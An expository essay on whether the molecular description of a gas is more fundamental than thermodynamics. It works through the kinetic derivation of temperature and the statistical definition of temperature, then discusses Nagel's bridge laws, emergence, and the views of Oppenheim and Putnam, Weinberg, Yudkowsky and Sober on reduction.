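# Temperature, molecular motion and the question of which level of description is fundamental

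## Temperature, molecular motion and the meaning of reduction

Temperature is the quantity that a thermometer measures and that becomes equal in two bodies left in contact for long enough. It belongs to thermodynamics, the branch of physics that deals with heat and work and describes a body by a few large-scale quantities, such as volume and pressure. Since the nineteenth century, physicists have also explained the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. The more energetically the molecules move, on average, the hotter the gas. Philosophers call this a reduction, which means that a higher-level theory, law or property is explained by or derived from something at a lower level. The temperature of a gas has been their standard example for more than sixty years.

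Most of the physics in this example is well established. Philosophers disagree about whether it makes the molecular description the more fundamental one, and about what "fundamental" means in that claim.

### Temperature before atoms

People measured temperature long before most physicists accepted that atoms exist, and for a long time they measured it badly. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that every workman marked thermometers by his own standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". Makers partly solved this problem with fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as the melting of ice and the boiling of water. It was harder to set the scale between those points. The NYU notes compare mercury, alcohol and water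 thermometers that all show 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury shows 50, the alcohol shows 44 and the water 26. To find out which liquid is right, an experimenter would already have to know the true temperature.

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault got round this by checking only whether thermometers of one type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of glass read 360.5 and one made with another read 354. Two air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 of a degree up to about 340. But a thermometer containing a sulphurous gas instead of air differed by almost three degrees at 320. Air was therefore the best substance available, but the scale still depended on how one substance happens to expand.

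In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a temperature scale that does not depend on any particular substance. He started from the French engineer Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, which produce work as heat passes from a hot body to a cold one. Carnot had argued that the work a perfect engine gets from a given quantity of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whatever fluid is inside. Thomson therefore chose the degrees so that one unit of heat, descending through one degree, yields the same work anywhere on the scale. His scale differed from the modern kelvin scale. He still thought the conversion of heat into work "probably impossible", and on the 1848 scale the point that an air thermometer marks as −273° lies infinitely far down. On the modern scale, zero lies at −273.15 °C, and the ratio of two temperatures equals the ratio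 of the heat a perfect engine takes in at one to the heat it gives off at the other.

All of these methods rely on thermal equilibrium. The reading of a thermometer in a water bath changes for a while and then stops, and the person reading it assumes that the thermometer and the water have reached the same temperature. The reading is useful because two bodies that would each be in equilibrium with the same thermometer would also be in equilibrium with each other. Thermodynamic temperature is the quantity that is equal for all such bodies. Defining it, measuring it and stating laws about it require no reference to molecules.

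### From collisions to the gas law

The molecular account begins with pressure. Fowler's *Kinetic Theory of Gases* reports that in 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli described a weighted piston held up by "very minute corpuscles" that strike it again and again. The modern derivation follows the same idea, and the version here comes from the OpenStax textbook chapter *Pressure, Temperature, and RMS Speed*.

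Suppose N identical molecules, each of mass m, move in a rigid rectangular box. They obey Newton's laws, take up a negligible share of the volume, and exert forces only when they collide. Their collisions lose no energy. Their motion is random and has no preferred direction.

Follow one molecule that moves towards the right-hand wall with velocity vₓ in that direction. When it bounces, vₓ reverses and the other two components of its velocity stay as they were, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. If the box has length l, the molecule travels a distance 2l before it strikes the same wall again, which takes a time 2l/vₓ. Force is change of momentum per unit of time, so the average force of this molecule on the wall is

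2mvₓ ÷ (2l/vₓ) = mvₓ²/l.

Adding the contributions of all N molecules gives a total force of Nm⟨vₓ²⟩/l, where the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules. Because the motion favours no direction, the averages of the squared velocity along the three axes are equal, and each is a third of the average squared speed ⟨v²⟩. Pressure is force divided by the area of the wall, and the area times l is the volume V. So

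PV = (1/3)Nm⟨v²⟩.

The kinetic energy of a molecule is ½mv², which turns the equation into

PV = (2/3)N⟨KE⟩.

The calculation does not include collisions between molecules, but it relies on their effect, which is to make an initially orderly motion random. The pressure on the wall also fluctuates from moment to moment, but there are so many impacts that the fluctuation is normally far too small to notice.

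Nothing so far mentions temperature. It comes in from outside, through a law that experimenters found by squeezing and heating real gases: PV = NkT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Setting the two expressions for PV equal gives

⟨KE⟩ = (3/2)kT.

For nitrogen at 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, this comes to about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so its typical speed (the square root of ⟨v²⟩) is about 517 metres per second. *Kinetic Theory*, an online text that uses the same example, notes that this is well above the cruising speed of a large airliner. This energy includes only movement from place to place. A nitrogen molecule also rotates, which adds to the energy of the gas but does not push on the walls.

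The molecule's mass does not appear in the last equation, so helium and xenon at the same temperature have the same average kinetic energy per molecule, although a xenon atom is about 33 times as heavy and moves less than a fifth as fast. This is substantial evidence for the molecular account, because it identifies average kinetic energy, rather than speed or momentum, as the feature of molecular motion that corresponds to temperature. Physicists call this average, expressed in degrees, the kinetic temperature. It is a property of the molecules as a group, since a single molecule has a kinetic energy but no temperature in the ordinary sense.

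### What temperature is in general

The kinetic temperature equals the thermodynamic temperature in a simple gas like this, but not in some other systems, so physicists needed a definition that would cover every case. They found one in statistical mechanics, which derives the large-scale behaviour of bodies from the statistics of their parts.

The definition uses two kinds of state. A microstate is the complete state of a system's smallest parts, which for a gas means the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is specified by a few large-scale quantities, such as energy, volume and pressure, and very many microstates share it. If a box holds four molecules and we record only whether each is in the left or the right half, there are sixteen possible arrangements. Six have two molecules in each half, and only one has all four on the left. With a hundred molecules, about 10²⁹ arrangements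 have an even split, and still only one has them all on the left. Real positions and velocities vary continuously, so physicists divide their ranges into small cells to make the microstates countable.

Entropy, in the statistical account, is Boltzmann's constant times the logarithm of the number W of microstates that fit the macrostate:

S = k ln W.

The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann arrived at the relation in the 1870s, and Max Planck later put it in this form, according to Binghamton University's *The kinetic theory of gases*. The logarithm is there for convenience, to make entropies add up as volumes and energies do. Two separate bodies together have W₁ × W₂ microstates, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

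Temperature then follows from how entropy changes with energy:

1/T = ∂S/∂E,

with the volume and the number of molecules held constant. In words, the temperature of a body is low if a little extra energy opens up many new microstates in proportion to those it already has, and high if the same energy opens up few.

The formula explains why thermometers work. Suppose 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the average energy of a gas molecule at 300 K, passes from a large body at 600 K to a large body at 300 K. The entropy of the cold body rises by 1.5k, which multiplies its number of microstates by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The entropy of the hot body falls by 0.75k, which divides its number by about 2.1. The pair ends up with about 2.1 times as many microstates as before. For a transfer of one joule, the factor is roughly e raised to the power 10²⁰. If every microstate is equally likely, the transfer from hot to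 cold is overwhelmingly probable and the reverse almost never happens. The flow stops when a further transfer would not increase the number of microstates, which happens when ∂S/∂E, and so T, is the same in both bodies. Counting microstates therefore explains why temperatures are equal in equilibrium, which thermodynamics takes from experience.

The kinetic relation also follows as a special case. The velocities of N molecules have 3N components, and when N is large, the number of ways to share a total energy E among them grows in proportion to E raised to the power 3N/2. The entropy is therefore (3/2)Nk ln E plus terms that do not depend on E. Its rate of change with energy is (3/2)Nk/E, and setting this equal to 1/T gives E = (3/2)NkT, or (3/2)kT for each molecule. Motion enters this derivation through the power 3N/2, which is specific to freely moving particles, and is not part of the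 definition of temperature.

### Nagel's model of reduction

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), the American philosopher Ernest Nagel used the example of a gas to define reduction precisely, as the explanation of one theory by another through logical deduction. Some reductions are straightforward, such as that of Galileo's laws of falling bodies to Newton's mechanics, because both theories use the same vocabulary of distance, time and acceleration. Thermodynamics is harder to reduce to mechanics because it contains terms, such as "temperature", that mechanics lacks. Trivial exceptions aside, a valid deduction cannot end in a statement about temperature if none of its premises mention temperature.

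Nagel therefore laid down two formal conditions. The first, connectability, requires an assumption that links each missing term to terms of the lower-level theory. Philosophers now call such a link a bridge law. For the gas, the bridge law is that temperature is proportional to mean kinetic energy. The second condition, derivability, requires that the laws of the higher-level theory follow logically from the lower-level theory and the bridge laws. In the gas example, the premises are Newton's mechanics, the hypothesis that a gas consists of tiny elastic molecules, a statistical assumption about how their positions and velocities are distributed, and the bridge law. The first three premises give PV = (2/3)N⟨KE⟩, and adding the bridge law, ⟨KE⟩ = (3/2)kT, gives PV = NkT.

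Stated this way, the reduction looks circular, because the derivation of ⟨KE⟩ = (3/2)kT given earlier took the gas law as a premise, and now the gas law follows from it. Nagel conceded that if the gas law were the only consequence of the kinetic theory, the bridge law would be an ad hoc assumption, supported only by the law it was meant to explain. But the theory has many other consequences. If the molecules are given a size and a weak attraction for one another, it yields the van der Waals law, which fits real gases better than PV = NkT. The number of molecules in a given volume of gas can also be calculated from thermal measurements, from Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a fluid) and from the structure of crystals, and the results agree. For Nagel, a worthwhile reduction needs this sort of support as well as the formal conditions, and it is always a relation between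 theories as they stand at some date. Thermodynamics reduces to the mechanics of the later nineteenth century, with its statistical assumptions about molecules, but not to the mechanics of 1700.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes Nagel's account of reduction as derivation from rival accounts of it as translation of one vocabulary into another or as explanation. On the explanatory account, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, one theory reduces another if it accounts for all the same observations more systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* notes a drawback: without a link between the theories themselves, the success of the new one gives no reason to keep trusting the old one. Engineers still use PV = NkT, and Nagel's derivation shows why they are justified in doing so. Critics have objected that strict derivation fails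 even in textbook cases, but Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, argue that Nagel's model is the right analysis and that none of the standard difficulties is decisive.

### What kind of statement is a bridge law?

Nagel considered three ways to read the bridge law that ties the temperature of a gas to the average energy of molecular motion.

Nagel denied that the bridge law is true in virtue of meaning, as it is true that uncles are male. A person can report that the milk is at 10 °C, and understand the report, without having heard of molecules, and no textbook establishes the bridge law by analysing the word "temperature". Even if physicists now define temperature as molecular energy, the gas law that needed explaining was about temperature in the older sense, and someone would still have to show that the old and new quantities correspond.

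The bridge law might instead be a convention. Nobody can directly observe the energies of a gas's molecules, so perhaps physicists stipulate that a thermometer reading counts as a measure of molecular energy. Such a stipulation would connect the theory to experiment, but no experiment could refute the stipulation itself.

The proportionality between temperature and molecular energy might instead be an empirical fact. Kinetic theory relates the energy of a gas's molecules to other measurable properties, such as the gas's viscosity and the rate at which it conducts heat. An experimenter can calculate the energy from measurements of those properties, measure the temperature separately, and check whether the two are proportional.

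Nagel thought the bridge law could be defended as either a convention or a factual claim, depending on how a given exposition builds up the theory. He insisted only that it has to be added and that the meanings of words cannot supply it. For gases, the factual reading seems better. The case for a convention rests on the lack of independent access to molecular energies, but physicists were already gaining that access in 1920, when Otto Stern measured the speeds of silver atoms in a beam from a hot source. Nagel's later work also leans towards the factual reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, by 1970 he held that bridge laws state either that two properties are identical or that a law connects the things to which the two terms apply. Philosophers still disagree about which. If a law merely correlates a gas's temperature with its mean kinetic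 energy, we still have to explain why they go together, which we would not have to do if they were identical.

Starting from the general definition of temperature, 1/T = ∂S/∂E, a physicist can derive ⟨KE⟩ = (3/2)kT for a simple gas instead of postulating it. But the entropy in this derivation is defined by counting microstates, while thermodynamic entropy is measured by adding up heat divided by temperature. The reduction therefore still needs a bridge law, which now states that these two entropies are the same quantity. Much more of the reduction depends on this law than on the one about gases.

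A higher-level property still exists after a successful reduction. Nagel gives the example of headaches, which would be no less real if physiologists explained them by finding exactly what conditions produce them. By contrast, chemists and physicists of the eighteenth century explained heat by caloric, a fluid that they thought flowed from hot bodies to cold ones, and later physicists concluded that caloric does not exist. Physicists kept temperature, however, because the molecular theory explained why thermometer readings had been correct.

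### Supervenience and emergence

Philosophers often want a weaker relation than reduction, such as supervenience. A higher-level property supervenes on lower-level facts if the property cannot differ without some difference in those facts. For example, two boxes of gas that match molecule for molecule, and also in their walls and forces, must have the same temperature. The walls and forces have to match because temperature, on the general definition, depends on the microstates a system could occupy as well as the one it is in. Two gases at the same temperature need not match, however, since an enormous number of molecular arrangements give a gas at 300 K.

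If temperature supervenes on the lower-level facts, those facts fix what the temperature is. Supervenience by itself doesn't explain why they do, and it leaves open whether anyone could work out the temperature from them. Someone can therefore accept supervenience and still deny that the higher level reduces to the lower.

Such a person believes in what is usually called emergence, the appearance at a higher level of properties or laws that the parts lack. The word covers two different claims. A property is weakly emergent if the parts lack it but it follows in principle from the parts and their arrangement. Gas pressure is an example, because no single molecule exerts a steady pressure, but the collision argument shows how a large number of them together do. A property is strongly emergent if it does not follow even in principle from complete knowledge of the parts and the laws that govern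 them.

The British philosopher C. D. Broad gave the best-known illustration of the strong claim in 1925. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the microscopic structure of atoms. The archangel could deduce the structure of ammonia and predict its effect on the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it, but could not predict what ammonia smells like. Broad also thought that the properties of water could not be predicted from those of hydrogen and oxygen. Quantum theory now weakens that example, because it explains the bond between the atoms and much else about water.

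Nagel replied to Broad that a conclusion about smells cannot follow from premises that do not mention smells, just as a conclusion about temperature cannot follow from mechanics without a bridge law. A property is therefore emergent only relative to a particular theory. The behaviour of water was emergent relative to the atomic theory of 1800 and is much less so relative to today's. This is a good reply to anyone who infers strong emergence from a gap in vocabulary, but it does not fully answer Broad, because one can still ask whether the bridge laws are further facts that nothing at the lower level accounts for. For the temperature of a gas the answer seems to be no, because counting microstates gives a quantity that has every role temperature has, including determining which way heat flows. No one has a comparable account of the smell of ammonia, which is why most modern defenders of strong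 emergence take their examples from conscious experience rather than physics.

### Three senses of "fundamental"

If the gas law reduces to mechanics, mechanics seems to be more fundamental than the gas law. But one thing can be more fundamental than another without the second reducing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on scientific reduction observes that one may hold that a state of the body is more fundamental than a pain and still deny that the pain reduces to it. There is also more than one way to rank things by how fundamental they are.

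A theory is fundamental in derivation if other theories can be derived from it and it is not derived from them. Newtonian mechanics, combined with statistical assumptions, is fundamental in this sense relative to the gas law, which can be derived from it.

Things are fundamental in existence if other things depend on them to exist. A gas cannot exist without molecules, but a molecule can exist alone in empty space, where there is no gas and no gas pressure.

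A principle is fundamental in scope if it holds for the widest range of systems and is least likely to be overturned. In this sense, thermodynamics can be more fundamental than the molecular description. The second law of thermodynamics, which states that the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease, applies to steam engines, chemical reactions and starlight. The model of small elastic molecules applies to thin gases, and it uses classical mechanics, which quantum mechanics has since replaced as the theory of atoms.

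Philosophers of physics distinguish the senses of "fundamental" in slightly different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on physics lists empirical power, simplicity or elegance, and a more accurate inventory of the world. Under any such list, one physicist may call mechanics fundamental because the gas law follows from it, while another calls thermodynamics fundamental because it survived the replacement of classical mechanics, and the two need not disagree about how gases behave. Much of the dispute comes from writers using the word in different senses. A real disagreement begins when someone infers one sense from another, for instance by arguing that because there is no gas without molecules, every law of heat must be derivable from the laws of molecules.

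## The view that the lower level is fundamental

Many physicists and a good number of philosophers think that the molecular description of a gas is more fundamental than the thermodynamic one. They claim that gases obey the laws of heat because of how molecules behave, and that molecules behave that way because of the laws that govern atoms and, at a lower level, elementary particles. They still accept that gases have temperatures and that engineers are right to use thermodynamics.

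### The unity of science

In *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958), the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam sorted the objects of science into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups. In their scheme, everything above the lowest level breaks down completely into things on the level below. They called the reduction of a science of wholes to a science of their parts a "micro-reduction". They used the explanatory sense of reduction that Oppenheim had worked out with Kemeny, which does not require a bridge law for every term.

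Micro-reduction is transitive, so if psychology reduces to the biology of nerve cells, cell biology to chemistry, and chemistry to atomic physics, then psychology reduces to atomic physics. Oppenheim and Putnam agreed with their critics that nobody will ever derive a person's behaviour directly from elementary particles, but replied that the unity of science requires only the separate reductions.

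Oppenheim and Putnam also ruled out trivial reductions. Anyone could "explain" why water is transparent by giving its atoms the property of being atoms of a transparent substance. To prevent this, they allowed a reducing theory to use only the properties that scientists already use at its level, such as mass and electric charge for particles. A reduction can fail under this rule. For example, a theory of atoms that left out their electrical properties might be unable to account for chemistry.

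Oppenheim and Putnam's direct evidence was the record of past reductions, including Watson and Crick's recent model of DNA, which explained how cells copy genetic information. They also argued that single cells existed before animals did, and that when parts come together to form a whole, it is natural to look to the parts for the causes of its properties. This expectation is stronger when chemists can assemble a substance from its components and get the same properties every time. Oppenheim and Putnam thought these arguments made it reasonable to work on the assumption that all science can be unified, though they did not think they had proved it.

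Oppenheim and Putnam put a telephone booth on the level of molecules, and a box of gas belongs there too. Thermodynamics and molecular mechanics describe the same box of molecules using different quantities, so knowing what the box contains does not settle how the two theories are related. Guo, in *Two Approaches to Reduction*, calls Oppenheim and Putnam's approach "ontology-first", because it starts from what things consist of and assumes that the theories will be related accordingly. The alternative is to derive one theory from the other first, and then draw conclusions about the things they describe. Nobody now doubts that a gas consists of molecules, but Guo considers it still questionable whether thermodynamics can be reduced to their statistical mechanics, and in what sense.

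### Arrows of explanation

The physicist Steven Weinberg defended a similar view for a practical reason. In 1987 the United States Congress was deciding whether to build a particle accelerator that would cost 4.4 billion dollars. Opponents of the project included Philip Anderson, a solid-state physicist who held that each level of complexity has laws of its own. In *Newtonianism, reductionism and the art of congressional testimony*, Weinberg (1987) granted that particle physics was less certain than the opponents' fields to produce new technology soon, and no more profound, but argued that it was more fundamental.

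When scientists ask why a general law is true, part of the answer is usually another law. Weinberg pictured an arrow running from the explaining law to the one it explains. For example, a gas heated in a closed box presses harder on the walls because its molecules move faster. The molecules have the masses and forces they have because of the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei, which in turn obey the standard model, the current theory of elementary particles. Weinberg's main claim was that anyone who starts anywhere in science and keeps asking "why?" ends up at the physics of the very small.

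The convergence of explanations is an empirical discovery, and a fairly recent one. The arrows might have led back to several unconnected sources or gone round in a circle. Weinberg thought that Kelvin, around 1900, still regarded physics and chemistry as separate sciences on an equal footing. In the 1920s and 1930s, Niels Bohr and Erwin Schrödinger believed that the known laws of physics were inadequate for understanding life.

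The weak point of this view is how to decide which law explains which. Newton's laws of motion and gravity explain Kepler's laws of planetary orbits, but logic alone does not show this, since Newton and others first derived the law of gravity from Kepler's laws. In *Can Science Explain Everything?* (2002), Weinberg considered whether the more general law is the one that explains, but pointed out that Kepler's laws also hold, as far as classical mechanics applies, for an electron orbiting a nucleus, where gravity plays no part. He offered no precise definition and relied on physicists' agreement about particular cases. The direction of explanation is easier to defend in the gas example. The gas law follows from the mechanics of molecules plus statistical assumptions, but nobody could recover the mechanics from the gas law, because many different laws of motion would produce it.

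Weinberg also accepted that a theory can explain a fact before anyone can calculate that fact from it. He wrote in 2002 that the theory of the strong nuclear force explains the mass of the proton, even though physicists could not yet calculate it. His confidence seems to have been justified, since in 2008 a group of physicists calculated the mass on supercomputers and came within a few per cent of the measured value.

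A calculation can succeed without explaining its result. Weinberg described computer calculations from the 1960s of how much helium formed in the first minutes after the big bang. If the universe expanded faster, the calculations gave more helium, which was puzzling because there would have been less time for the reactions. Helium needs neutrons, and neutrons were steadily turning into protons. Faster expansion meant faster cooling, so more neutrons were left by the time helium could form. All the physics was in the equations, but a person still had to find this explanation. Weinberg expected thermodynamics to survive as a separate science for a similar reason. A record of every molecule in a glass of water would be a mountain of computer tape in which nobody could recognise the temperature.

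Weinberg disagreed with Oppenheim and Putnam about the role of parts in explanation. In The New York Review of Books in 1995, he used the name "petty reductionism" for the doctrine that things behave as they do because of their constituents, which he said is only sometimes true. Einstein, for example, explained Newton's theory of gravity by a new principle about space and time, without finding smaller constituents. Weinberg defended "grand reductionism", the view that nature is as it is because of simple universal laws, together with initial conditions and historical accidents. Both doctrines apply to a gas, which may be why people so easily confuse them.

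### Levels as a feature of models

Weinberg thought that the order of explanation exists in nature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, holds that nature has no order of levels because it has only one level, that of elementary fields and forces. According to his *Reductionism* (2008), only people's models have several levels.

His example is a Boeing 747. An engineer's computer model of the airflow includes wings and lift but no quarks. A model of every particle in the aircraft would need no separate entry for the wings, yet someone who studied it could work out where the wings were. The wings are real, but they are not something in addition to the particles. We need the engineer's model because the particle model would not fit on all the computers in the world.

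Yudkowsky also recalls a former naval gunner who insisted that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells, because Newton's laws govern things at that speed. Yudkowsky replied that relativity is always more accurate, only slower to use. For a shell travelling at 800 metres per second, the relativistic corrections are a few parts in a trillion. The gunner had a good reason to calculate with Newton's laws, but he wrongly took it to show that those laws, rather than relativity, govern shells.

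One reader objected that nobody can build the particle model of the aircraft to check whether its predictions would be better. This is a fair point about aircraft, so support for Yudkowsky's claim has to come from systems simple enough for physicists to calculate at both levels, such as a dilute gas or a small molecule. Another reader asked how anyone knows that a lowest level exists. The claim about temperature does not depend on the answer, since molecules can be more fundamental than the laws of heat even if there is no lowest level.

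In *Heat vs. Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky considers the puzzle of how people could study heat and molecular motion as two subjects for so long if both belong to a single reality. In 1824 Sadi Carnot knew a great deal about heat and, separately, about mechanics. Yudkowsky compares these two bodies of knowledge to two filing baskets in one head. To someone like Carnot, the world seems to contain hot things and moving things, and nothing he knows about either shows that they are connected.

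Yudkowsky then imagines a physicist from the future who tells such a person that heat and motion always occur together. Two thinkers refuse to accept that heat and motion could be the same thing.

The first argues that we have two words, "heat" and "motion", because they have different meanings, and that we recognise heat and motion by different signs, since hot things melt or catch fire while moving things change position. Yudkowsky answers that this thinker confuses words with what they refer to. "2 + 2" and "4" are different strings of characters for the same number. Astronomers had to observe the sky, not study the names, to learn that the morning star and the evening star are one planet.

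The second thinker can easily imagine a world in which rubbing things together does not warm them, and concludes that heat and motion are different properties, joined in our world by a law of nature. On this reading, motion brings caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, into existence. Yudkowsky answers that the thinker has mistaken an identity for a law. The physicist was offering something closer to a rule of inference, that if someone tells you there is heat, you can conclude that there is motion. He did not mean that one thing produces another. The imagined world seems possible only because the thinker does not know the derivation. Someone who knows it can no longer describe a gas that stays cold while its molecules move and collide exactly as they do in our world.

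The second answer supports the view better, because a bridge law that states an identity adds no further fact to explain. But the answer works only if the identity is correct, and "heat is motion" is too loose. The general definition of temperature refers to microstates and energy, not to motion, so the second thinker is right that temperature and average motion need not correspond. Yudkowsky himself insists that it is easy to suggest that two things are the same and hard to show how.

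### Correction from below

The strongest argument for treating the lower level as fundamental is that it lets physicists calculate where the higher-level theory stops working. For example, a gas has a definite temperature in thermodynamics, but physicists can use what they know about its molecules to calculate how definite that temperature is.

Take a sample of N molecules that exchanges energy with surroundings at a steady temperature T. The kinetic energy of one molecule averages (3/2)kT, and collisions keep changing it, with a standard deviation of √(3/2) kT. For N independent molecules the average total is N times as large. The standard deviation grows only by a factor of √N, because some molecules are above the average while others are below it. The relative fluctuation is therefore

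√(3N/2) kT ÷ (3/2)NkT = √(2/(3N)),

or about 0.8/√N. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, uses the rounder figure of 1/√N to mark the limits within which temperature is a useful quantity.

A single temperature describes a large sample of gas almost perfectly but a small one badly. For 100 molecules, 1/√N is 10 per cent. The more exact factor gives 8 per cent, so at 300 K the sample's kinetic temperature fluctuates by about 24 degrees. For 10²⁰ molecules, slightly less than a teaspoonful of ordinary air, 1/√N is one part in ten billion, and the kinetic temperature fluctuates by about 24 billionths of a degree. Strictly speaking, the energy fluctuates while the surroundings stay at 300 K.

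Classical thermodynamics has no variable for the number of molecules, N. It describes an amount of gas by weight or volume, so a physicist who knew nothing else would have no reason to expect it to become inaccurate at 100 molecules. The molecular theory explains both why thermodynamics succeeds and how large its errors are, as relativity does for Newton's laws when they are applied to an artillery shell.

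Weinberg applied the same reasoning to the harder case of black holes. Thermodynamics applies to them, but not because they contain many molecules, so it seems to apply more widely than the theory from which Boltzmann derived it. Weinberg replied that thermodynamics does not apply everywhere, since it has no meaning for a single atom. He added that physicists find out whether it applies to a system by deriving it from what they know about that system. He compared thermodynamics to Euclid's geometry, which works for steel triangles and for lines of sight but fails in strong gravity, and general relativity explains where that geometry works.

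Corrections have sometimes started from the higher level. In the nineteenth century, measurements of how much heat gases absorb disagreed with what classical mechanics predicted for their molecules. The measurements showed that the molecular theory was wrong but not what should replace it. Physicists found the replacement in quantum mechanics, which is again a theory of the lower level. So the argument from correction establishes an asymmetry in accuracy, but someone could accept that and still maintain that thermodynamics, within its limits, explains things in its own way.

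### Deriving an approximation

The strict deduction that Nagel required almost never succeeds, even in his easy case of Galileo and Newton. Galileo held that a falling body gains speed at a constant rate, but in Newton's theory the earth's pull grows as the body gets closer, so the acceleration rises by about three parts in 100,000 over a fall of 100 metres. Newton's theory therefore contradicts Galileo's law, so the law cannot be deduced from it.

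The same difficulty arises with gases. Real molecules take up space and attract one another, so PV = NkT is wrong by about half a per cent for carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The difficulty also applies to the second law, because statistical mechanics implies only that the entropy of a closed system very probably does not decrease, as Norton observes in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*.

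In 1967 the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner proposed a repair, under which the lower-level theory need only entail a corrected version of the higher-level theory, close enough to the original to stand in for it. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues developed this into the model of reduction they defend under Nagel's name. For a gas, a physicist first adds assumptions to the molecular theory, such as that the molecules are small and far apart. The theory, these assumptions and the bridge law together yield PV = NkT plus some small terms. The physicist then compares this result with the original gas law and finds that the two nearly agree.

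The two theories can still support each other after a reduction of this kind. Tešić reports in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction* that Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues used probability theory to argue that evidence for either theory then also supports the other. For example, observing Brownian motion gives an engineer a little more reason to trust the gas law.

Accepting the repair means conceding that nobody derives thermodynamics as its founders stated it. People who hold that the lower level is fundamental can readily accept this, since a derivation that reproduced the old theory exactly would reproduce its errors too, and the argument from correction would fail. A more awkward problem is that "close enough" has no general measure. A discrepancy of half of one per cent is negligible in a bicycle pump but not in a precise gas thermometer. Winther (2009),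 in *Schaffner's Model of Theory Reduction*, finds a tension within the model itself between the aim of deducing a theory and the aim of correcting it.

Some philosophers go further and leave out the bridge laws. *Reconsidering the Role of Bridge Laws In Inter-Theoretical Reductions* (2009) describes this "new-wave" model, in which the lower-level theory yields only an analogous image of the old theory, in lower-level terms. For the gas, the image would be PV = (2/3)N⟨KE⟩, which contains no temperature term. This avoids the dispute over what kind of statement a bridge law is, but the similarity between the image and the gas law must then connect the two theories, as the bridge laws did.

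A reduction that allows approximation can succeed by degrees. Dizadji-Bahmani (2012) examined two derivations of the second law and judged both partially successful. The molecular theory is therefore fundamental in derivation for the gas law, to a very good approximation, and less clearly so for thermodynamics as a whole. Weinberg and Yudkowsky could reply that their claim is about nature and does not depend on anyone completing the derivation. Norton separates the two claims, because one can find that the processes at one level are nothing but processes at another without being able to explain the theory of the first level by the theory of the second. The evidence that heating a gas is nothing but a change in its molecules is stronger than the evidence for any particular derivation.

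### Why heat survived and phlogiston did not

If the new theory yields only something similar to the old one, and the similarity is slight enough, scientists should conclude that the old theory described nothing. Philosophers call this elimination, and their usual example is phlogiston. *Heat vs. Motion* mentions it as an early theory of heat, though chemists used it mainly to explain burning. They believed that a burning body gives off phlogiston, and that a candle in a closed jar goes out when the air can hold no more.

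Metals were a problem for the phlogiston theory because they get heavier when they burn. If 24 grams of magnesium burn completely, about 40 grams of white powder remain. In the 1770s and 1780s, Antoine Lavoisier explained that the added weight came from oxygen, a gas the metal takes from the air. Chemists could keep some of what they had learned under the old theory, such as that burning and rusting are the same kind of process. But in the new chemistry, burning bodies mainly take in oxygen, and nothing with the properties of phlogiston leaves every burning body.

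Physicists kept temperature, by contrast, because by counting microstates they found a molecular quantity that does nearly everything they had believed temperature does. Caloric is an intermediate case. Carnot thought that all the caloric entering an engine comes out at the cold end, as water does in a mill, but some of the heat turns into work. Physicists gave up the fluid and kept his result about perfect engines.

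Yudkowsky's claim that there is only one level does not eliminate temperature. A report that the gas is at 300 K is true because it summarises a fact about the molecules and the microstates open to them, just as a report about the wings of a 747 summarises a fact about its particles. There is no such fact behind a report of how much phlogiston is left in a log. The claim does raise the question of whether temperature causes anything that the molecules do not, a question the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed about higher-level properties in general.

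## The view that each level has laws and explanations of its own

Many philosophers, and some physicists who study solids and liquids, agree that a gas consists only of molecules but deny that the molecules always provide the best explanation of what the gas does. In their view, the sciences above particle physics have their own laws and explanations, and replacing these with statements about particles would lose something. Philosophers call this the autonomy of the higher levels. Its defenders offer several separate arguments, some much bolder than others.

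### The square peg

Hilary Putnam, who had defended the unity of science with Oppenheim in 1958, later became one of its best-known critics. In *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975), he used a simple example to defend the autonomy of the mind. A board has two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch on each side. A cubical wooden peg, 15/16 of an inch on each edge, goes through the square hole but not the round one. The sizes and shapes explain why, given that the peg and the board are both rigid. The diagonal of the peg's face is about 1.33 inches, which is too long for the round hole.

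In principle, calculating the movements of every atom in the peg and the board could give the same result. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, if it was one at all, because it would bury the few relevant facts under an enormous number of irrelevant ones. His main premise is that a more general explanation is objectively better. The explanation based on shape applies to a peg of oak or steel, however its atoms are arranged, while the atomic calculation applies to only one peg.

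The philosopher Elliott Sober replied in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (1999) that an explanation with too much detail is still an explanation. He adds that it would be a mistake to say the peg gets stuck because it is green, since its colour, unlike its atoms, has no effect on whether it fits.

A supporter of Putnam might answer that the atoms, like the colour, could have been different without changing the result, as long as the dimensions stayed the same. Sober points out that a fair test would also require changing the dimensions while keeping every atom exactly as it was. That is impossible, because the positions of the atoms fix the dimensions. The test therefore cannot show that the dimensions do something the atoms do not.

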